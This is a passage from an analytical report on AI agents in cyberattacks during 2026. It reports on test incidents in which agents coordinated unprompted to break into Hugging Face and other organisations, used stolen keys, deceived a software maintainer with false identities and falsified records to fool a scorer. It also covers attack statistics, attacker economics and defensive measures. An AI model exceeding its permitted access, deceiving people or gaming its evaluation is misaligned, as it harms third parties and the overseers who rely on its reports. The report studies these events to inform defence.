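Nobody designed the division of labour in the Hugging Face attack, whereas people designed the harnesses that divide work among agents in GTG-1002's campaign and in ARTEX. OpenAI had, however, trained its models to collaborate through an official tool. The agent that started the board had spent hours on its task before concluding that it was impossible and asking other agents for help. Its successor, which had the same task and a larger budget, was responsible for about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of these assignments. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator.

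Some agents recruited others that had nearly used up their budgets, persuading them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would provide information for the rest. During the attack, new coordinators assigned agents to specialise in particular parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Agents can be much more likely to complete a multi-step attack if they share their results. Suppose an attack has three steps and a single agent has a 10% chance of completing each. It will complete all three about once in a thousand attempts. If 100 such agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them finishes is still only about 10%. If they share every success, all of them can move to the next step once any one of them completes the current step, and the group is almost certain to finish. Real agents would do worse than this, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places.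 But in the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's discovery did give hundreds of others a new starting point.

The agents also coordinated badly at times. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. A second agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, after which some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably could not have, but they could not determine how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. The group did not find a general way to deceive the scorer during the period studied.

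### Persistence beyond a single agent

OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and became more likely to use the message board the longer they worked. Some ran for days, with budgets far larger than those available in OpenAI's products. Persistence lets an agent complete difficult tasks, but it also gives the agent more time to find a forbidden way to complete them.

The operation could also outlast the agents that started it, because their notes, programs and stolen login details remained on the board. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal services. They didn't need a hidden program still running there. Shutting down every agent therefore does not end an intrusion if the stolen keys still work.

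But losing the coordinators did slow the agents down. When many agents stopped at once on 12 July, all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators were gone, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs. They attribute part of the decline to the attack's failure to produce anything useful about the scorer, so it is unclear how well the group would have replaced its coordinators if it had still had a promising lead.

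### Breaches in other tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Such a package can reach organisations that the agent has never examined, because their own software downloads it.

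AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own cyber tests. In one of them, an agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Maintainers decide which changes enter a program, so deceiving one can give an attacker access to every organisation that installs it. The agent turned to a person to complete a technical task, whereas the practice networks described earlier mostly leave out people who can be deceived or persuaded, and the phishing experiments start with an instruction to write to someone.

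Agents in the Hugging Face intrusion also tried to get access through people. They asked the owners of private datasets for permission to read the data, and a few owners agreed. One agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The change never reached Hugging Face's production systems. These examples show that agents will try to get access through people without being told to, but there are too few examples to estimate how often people would agree.

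On 28 September, AISI published a more systematic comparison, run entirely in simulation so that no real organisation could be harmed. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse were off. Because these figures count only completed attacks, it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra tried more often or only succeeded more often when it tried.

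### What limits the evidence

The developers had switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do. OpenAI later found that the harness and standing instructions it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These preliminary results are OpenAI's own, but they suggest that the July incident is a poor guide to how customers' agents behave. It is a better guide to what an attacker could do, since an attacker would want to remove such safeguards. However, few attackers could afford tens of thousands of agents, and the research model behind most of the activity was never available outside OpenAI.

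The tests were also unusual in ways that encouraged misbehaviour. Agents were told to exploit software, and some were given tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That is true of its scale, but the cases at Anthropic and AISI make it hard to believe that the underlying behaviour is rare. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

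Most of the evidence about the agents' reasoning comes from OpenAI, whose agents caused the harm. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed earlier, and one was added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. The researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models during six days at the company.

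They needed that access because the records were too long for people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. Agents had also falsified parts of the records in about 7% of the runs, apparently only in small experiments meant to deceive the scorer.

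Hugging Face's records confirm the break-in and its timing, but the evidence for the number of agents, their division of labour and their motives comes from OpenAI's data. METR had already called for independent investigations after such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wanted them to examine whether training had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions.

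### Consequences so far

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on 20 July and halted all training and use of the research model five days later. Its technical report describes earlier warning signs. Agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. An outage on 4 July exposed a serious compromise of an internal service, but OpenAI resumed the cyber tests on 7 July after some repairs. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

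California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the incident "entirely foreseeable", according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI's own timeline gives this claim considerable support, at least for agents leaving their test environment. It is more debatable whether the company could have foreseen 700 agents attacking another business.

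The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from those practices. The state also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

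Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed attacks. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tests the company ran. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of the cases public when the state sued.

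## What attack statistics show about attackers and defenders

The accidents in testing show how far agents can get on real networks, but not how often attackers use agents or whether more organisations suffer as a result. Several counts of attacks rose sharply in 2026, but none of them measures how many attacks ran without people. Security companies and government agencies count what they can observe, such as exploited flaws, alarms and requests for help, and those numbers also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

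### Google's count of exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group counts the flaws that attackers use in real attacks. It classes a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. The count combines Google's investigations with outside reports that Google considers reliable but can't always confirm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), attackers exploited an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January to August 2026, including 22 in August.

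August accounts for much of that increase. An average of 11 a month over eight months makes about 88 zero-days, so the other seven months had about 66, or between nine and ten a month, which is not much more than eight.

Zero-days don't turn up independently of one another. If they did, a month with 22 would occur less than once in a thousand months at that rate, and luck would be a poor explanation for August. But SecurityWeek notes that many attacks on phones in 2025 combined three or more flaws for a single purpose, so one campaign can add several to the count. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google itself warns that bursts of attacker activity and software vendors' publishing schedules can move its monthly figures.

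The yearly totals also fluctuate. Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and TechInformed reports that the total had stayed between 60 and 100 for five years. The count for the first eight months of 2026 almost equals the total for all of 2025, so 2026 will very probably end above 100.

Zero-day attacks were already increasing before the current AI models existed, although estimates of the increase vary. The security company Forescout counted 46% more of them in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to SC Media's *Zero-day exploitation surges, report finds* (2025). CrowdStrike recorded a 42% rise from 2024 to 2025, while Google recorded a 15% rise over the same period.

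Google's count of all exploited flaws, including n-days, changed more, from 127 in the whole of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting the zero-days gives a rough count of the n-days.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Others (the difference) | 2.5 | 7 |

On these averages, n-days account for about 60% of the growth. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published demonstrations of flaws, but gives no count of exploits that AI wrote. Its suggestion would fit the tests in which a known fix made exploitation much easier.

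Attackers also had many more flaws to choose from. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. If disclosures in 2025 ran at about January's level, the share for that year was 0.21%. By that rough comparison, exploitation grew because disclosures grew, and attackers did not become much more likely to exploit any given flaw.

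The most serious flaws are an exception. Attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rates as high risk in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, about four times as many per month. Disclosures of such flaws rose less steeply, from 131 in January to 350 in August. This is the clearest sign in Google's data that attackers are doing more with what they learn, but the data can't show whether AI is the reason.

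Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the modest rise in zero-days. AI models may be good at exploiting known flaws but not yet good enough to find important unknown ones, or attackers may be finding many zero-days with AI and using them unnoticed. He considers the second less likely, but the first is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel. A third explanation, which fits the tests better, is that developers restrict access to the models that find zero-days most reliably, while most ARTEX users run cheaper models and can break into plenty of organisations without a zero-day.

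### Counting agentic attacks

CrowdStrike observed about 45 "agentic" attacks in September and 126 in October up to the 29th, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which takes the figures from CyberScoop. The article does not define "attack". CrowdStrike can't have counted each target as a separate attack, since Vapor Panda alone attacked more than 200 organisations in the second half of October.

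Part of the increase may come from better detection. CrowdStrike investigated the theft from South Korean banks in early October and later published a list of traces that ARTEX leaves on a victim's machines. Analysts who know those traces can recognise an attack they would have filed as an ordinary intrusion a month earlier. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) notes that proving an attacker used AI remains difficult. Sophos had proof in one unusual case because the attackers had left their framework on a device it could examine. Counts of agentic attacks therefore mostly cover the attacks that analysts can recognise. If attackers moved from ARTEX to a program that leaves fewer traces, the count could fall while the attacks continued.

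CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks. In September, its chief executive, George Kurtz, told customers at the company's conference that "the new apex predator is the agent" and that defenders have "no time at all" to respond, as IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports. The second claim is an exaggeration. Many agents need hours to get through a network, and CrowdStrike's head of counter adversary operations, Adam Meyers, says that organisations with good monitoring can detect and stop them. A commercial interest like this affects which numbers a company publicises and how dramatically it presents them.

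Sources with other interests also indicate an increase. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, Britain's NCSC has recorded several incidents since September in which attackers used autonomous testing tools, and some of these incidents disrupted the victims' work. Infrawatch observed a sharp rise in ARTEX servers in early November. Agentic attacks almost certainly became more common in the autumn of 2026, but a near tripling within a month is too uncertain to extrapolate.

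Counts of servers are also hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX console. About 650 of them were identically configured and in two blocks of hosting, which leaves roughly 815 installations that look distinct. Only 155 of the 1,465 also ran other software that Censys classes as a threat. Some of the rest may belong to criminals who keep their tools on separate machines, some to security testers, and some to people who tried the program once.

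### Exploits within 48 hours

Another widely quoted figure comes from CrowdStrike's annual threat hunting report (2026). For flaws with a public proof of concept, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the proof of concept's publication. A proof of concept demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited, often with working code.

Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) gives the figure more loosely, as a share of the exploits of publicly disclosed flaws. The difference matters because a proof of concept gives attackers much of what they need, so flaws without one may take longer to exploit. The figure also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, which Google's data suggest are the vast majority, so it does not mean that a newly disclosed flaw has an 88% chance of being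 used in an attack within two days.

CrowdStrike states that this pattern predates the use of the most advanced AI models in vulnerability research. Its main example is React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software that became public in December 2025. Two Chinese groups attacked it within 24 hours, months before Claude Mythos Preview existed. Google Threat Intelligence Group had also noticed that Chinese espionage groups were getting faster at developing exploits and sharing them with one another. AI may further shorten the time between disclosure and attack, but attackers who prepared their tools in advance were already fast.

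A two-day delay is a serious problem for defenders whatever its cause. If a fix and a proof of concept appear on the same day, a company that installs fixes once every 30 days has about a 7% chance of installing this one within two days. If it installs fixes weekly, the chance is 29%. Only a company that fixes its internet-facing machines separately, within a day or so, would usually be in time.

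### Incidents in Britain

The NCSC counts incidents that organisations report to it, and it doesn't sell security products. In the year to 31 August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) reports that the previous annual review counted 204 nationally significant incidents.

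The other statistics would lead one to expect a rise rather than a fall of 61%. The fall is weak evidence that the threat has shrunk, because a drop of that size in one year could come from a change in how the agency sorts incidents. The count also stopped on 31 August, a month after the release of ARTEX and before most of the known attacks that used it. In June 2026, the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, gave another total, of 200 incidents that affected critical national infrastructure in the year to May.

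The NCSC's findings on how attackers got in are more informative than its totals. At large organisations, 88% of incidents (coincidentally the same figure as CrowdStrike's) began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a weakness in a remote access service. None of the uses of AI that the agency saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026).

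### When an attack pays

An attack can become more dangerous just by becoming cheaper, even if it is no more sophisticated. Suppose an attempt costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p*, and brings the attacker *V* when it succeeds. It is profitable on average when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, so a target must be worth more than *C* / *p* to the attacker.

| Invented example | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Smallest worthwhile target |
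|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled person works by hand | $1,000 | 10% | $10,000 |
| An agent works alone | $50 | 4% | $1,250 |
| The same agent meets better basic protection | $50 | 1% | $5,000 |
| The agent runs mostly on stolen AI access | $5 | 4% | $125 |

In the first two rows, the agent is less than half as likely to succeed as the person, but an attacker using it can profit from targets worth an eighth as much. A budget of $50,000 covers 50 attempts by the person, with five expected break-ins, or 1,000 attempts by the agent, with 40 expected break-ins. If there are enough targets, an attacker can do more damage with the agent despite its lower success rate.

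The fourth row is more plausible than it looks. Amazon used decoy systems to record the activity of ARTEX agents in October and November, and the most prominent campaign stole access to AI models. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the stolen keys paid for the computing the agents used to look for more keys.

The formula leaves out some costs that an agent doesn't reduce. If someone has to spend $2,000 worth of time negotiating a ransom or finding a buyer after each successful attack, the smallest worthwhile target rises by $2,000 in every row, because the attacker pays this only on success. It becomes $12,000 for the person and $3,250 for the agent, so the agent's advantage shrinks from a factor of eight to less than four. The cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point examined shows how much this last step can matter, since it had many break-ins but no income.

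An attacker may also lose something by being detected. A criminal in a country that does not extradite loses little, but an espionage service could lose access that took years to establish. For such a group, even a modest chance of detection may outweigh all the savings on labour. Google therefore expects stealthy espionage groups to use these systems selectively, according to TechRadar.

### Who should see more attacks

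According to this model, small organisations should become targets more often, because many were previously not worth a skilled person's time. Reported cases fit that prediction. CrowdStrike found four attackers' agent frameworks in directories open to the internet and described their campaigns from May to August 2026. One of the attackers attacked at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina and stole records from at least one, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes another campaign, investigated by the security company Kaspersky, in which Chinese-speaking operators used an agent framework to attack educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Hospitals and schools often have little money for security.

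The cases don't prove that small organisations now account for a larger share of victims. Criminals attacked schools and hospitals long before they had agents, and other AI-run campaigns targeted foreign ministries and banks. Testing this would require several years of victim counts by organisation size, which the Google, CrowdStrike and NCSC statistics described here don't include. A small clinic is less likely than a bank to hire investigators who could recognise an agent, so the available evidence probably understates AI-run attacks on small organisations.

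Suppliers should be attractive targets at almost any cost of attack. A software supplier might have 200 customers, each worth only $100 to an attacker. None is worth attacking separately, even with the $50 agent. But if breaking into the supplier gives access to the systems of 60 of them, the supplier is worth $6,000, nearly five times the agent's threshold. The evidence for this prediction is better. The ConnectWise attack exposed many customers through one company, and a Russian-speaking group, one of CrowdStrike's four, used agents to steal corporate customers' data from an American maker of customer management software.

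However, attackers had good reason to target suppliers before AI agents existed, because a supplier with thousands of customers easily passes the $10,000 threshold for a person working by hand. Agents change the incentive to attack smaller suppliers, such as those serving a few dozen small firms. Nobody has published data on whether attacks on these smaller suppliers are increasing.

An attacker who does not know how to break into a network has a success rate near zero, so a target would have to be worth an enormous amount to justify an attempt. A harness that raises the rate to even 1% at $50 an attempt makes a $5,000 target worthwhile. The third of CrowdStrike's four attackers, an Indonesian with limited technical training, gave Claude Code 819 ready-made sets of instructions (Mynavi News, *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明*, 2026). The attacker compromised several government domains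 and some private companies, but sometimes had to push the model to keep trying to get past a defence.

This is fairly direct evidence that agents can replace some skill, because CrowdStrike could examine the attacker's own framework, but one case can't show how many such people there are. CrowdStrike believes, with moderate confidence, that agents may be turning basic intrusions into a commodity. It adds that within 12 months, attackers with little skill could run campaigns as large as those of organised criminals or state-linked groups.

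Experts disagree about who counts as unskilled. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers describes Vapor Panda as an already sophisticated group. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Rohit Nambiar of Google called the group's campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for people who run others' attack programs without much understanding. Meyers has the better evidence, since CrowdStrike has studied the group's software and targets since 2021. The disagreement also shows that a shared harness can make skilled and unskilled attackers look alike.

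### Where defenders have the advantage

In the same formula, a defender can't do much about the price of AI models but can lower the chance of success or make each attempt take longer. Storm-0940's total of 151,000 failed logins is not very informative, because each one cost the attacker almost nothing. When locked accounts and strong login checks reduce the chance of success almost to zero, more attempts don't help, however cheap they are.

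Current frameworks are also noisy, which is a weakness defenders can exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC's advice of 24 November recommends several measures that do so. Limits on the number of requests slow agents down, and error messages that reveal nothing make it harder for them to choose their next step. Decoys in places where no legitimate user would go raise an alarm and use up an agent's budget. These measures make an attempt more expensive or less likely to succeed. But an alarm helps only if someone can respond to it, and many of the small targets in the economic argument have no one to do so.

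AI-written exploits often don't work. In Google's example from May, a zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI contained errors that probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and the vendor fixed the flaw after Google reported it. Broken exploits also take up defenders' time, because a defender who ignores a real exploit among them may lose a server. After the October PHP fixes, the security community had to check hundreds of supposed exploits one by one, as Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) reports.

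Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing their agents at important software. Public records undercount this work because cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own services without telling anyone outside, so only defenders benefit from the discovery.

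Vendors have to publish fixes for software that customers install themselves, and attackers can use those fixes to locate the flaws. Hacktron's AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote access products from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were within seven days. Customers who installed the fix promptly were better off than if an attacker had found the flaw first, but the rest were worse off than if nobody had found it. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

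Finding more flaws therefore helps only if customers install the fixes. Security teams faced 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August, and could expect attackers to use about 25 of the August flaws. Google recommends that organisations stop trying to patch everything and first repair the flaws that attackers exploit. Even perfect patching would leave many routes open. The NCSC finds that agents mostly exploit default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak programming interfaces.

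In principle, defenders could let agents make these repairs at the speed of an attack. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says the obstacle is more organisational than technical. An attacker faces no consequences if its agent crashes a hospital's booking system, but if the hospital's own agent crashes it while fixing a vulnerability, the defence has caused the damage it was meant to prevent. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk tasks, such as advising staff, and warns that automated defence may struggle to keep up with automated attack.

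### How long restricted access helps

Anthropic and OpenAI limit access to their strongest cyber capabilities so that defenders can use them first. The restrictions seem to matter, since attackers mostly run cheaper, less capable models. But all four attackers that CrowdStrike described got past the safeguards of commercial models, and one reached Claude through a Chinese reseller.

Open-weight models limit how long this approach can work. AISI has found that an open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier on its cyber tests. Once people have downloaded such a model, nobody can withdraw it or monitor its use. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical in September 2026, later took over AISI's hardened practice network. If the same lag applied to that task, an open-weight model could do it between January and April 2027.

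The lag varies by skill. Kimi K3 completed AISI's easier corporate network about three months after Claude Mythos Preview first did, but it had no successes on the test of exploits for Chrome's V8 engine. The lag may therefore be longer than four to seven months for the hardest exploits, but open-weight models can already carry out ordinary intrusions into weak networks.

A head start of a few months helps a software vendor that can repair hundreds of flaws in that time and deliver the fixes automatically, but it is of little use to a factory whose machines have run the same software for ten years. The head start also has to be long enough for the vendor to write the fix and the customer to install it.

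Harnesses spread even more easily than models. Vapor Panda began its ARTEX campaign nine days after the developer withdrew the code. Withdrawing a free program has little effect once thousands of people have had the chance to copy it. But a harness can do nothing without a capable model, so limits on models still affect the success rate of everyone who uses a harness.

AI thus helps both attackers and defenders, but its defensive benefits are uneven. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to benefit most from AI in defence, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. A large bank may end up safer than it was in 2025 while its smaller suppliers become less safe, which exposes the bank to attacks through them.

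### Official assessments and the sceptics

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. That was reasonable at the time, but the report predates Claude Mythos Preview, ARTEX and almost all of the year's attack data.

The NCSC is more worried in its annual review of November. Horne sees "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. He attributes this to old weaknesses, which attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale, rather than to new ways of attacking. The agency thinks it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI against known flaws in the ageing technology of Britain's critical infrastructure. It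 also expects that a ransomware attack on such infrastructure will likely involve AI-powered malware by then, as techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports.

Many sceptics make the same observation about old weaknesses but draw a calmer conclusion. Microsoft points out that ARTEX uses existing testing tools and introduces no new techniques, according to Help Net Security. Meyers says hacking with AI is not necessarily a new form of attack, and that its main danger is its speed and scale. Nambiar went further and said he saw no evidence of hacking without any human involvement, but that was before Google reported on exploit_agent, which found and exploited flaws without a person.

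The sceptics are right about the techniques in nearly all known cases. One possible exception is an attack that Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described to reporters in August. He said the attacker's agents used 50 flaws and routes, including zero-days, within ten hours, and estimated that people would have needed a couple of weeks. His company, which sells security products, was still investigating.

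The amount of harm to expect depends on what attacks cost as well as which techniques they use. If a known method costs a twentieth as much as before, attackers can use it against organisations that were previously not worth attacking, and those organisations' defences may not have improved. Victim numbers would show whether this is already happening on a large scale, but they are the weakest part of the current statistics. The NCSC's next annual count, for the year to August 2027, will be the first to cover a full year since the release of ARTEX.
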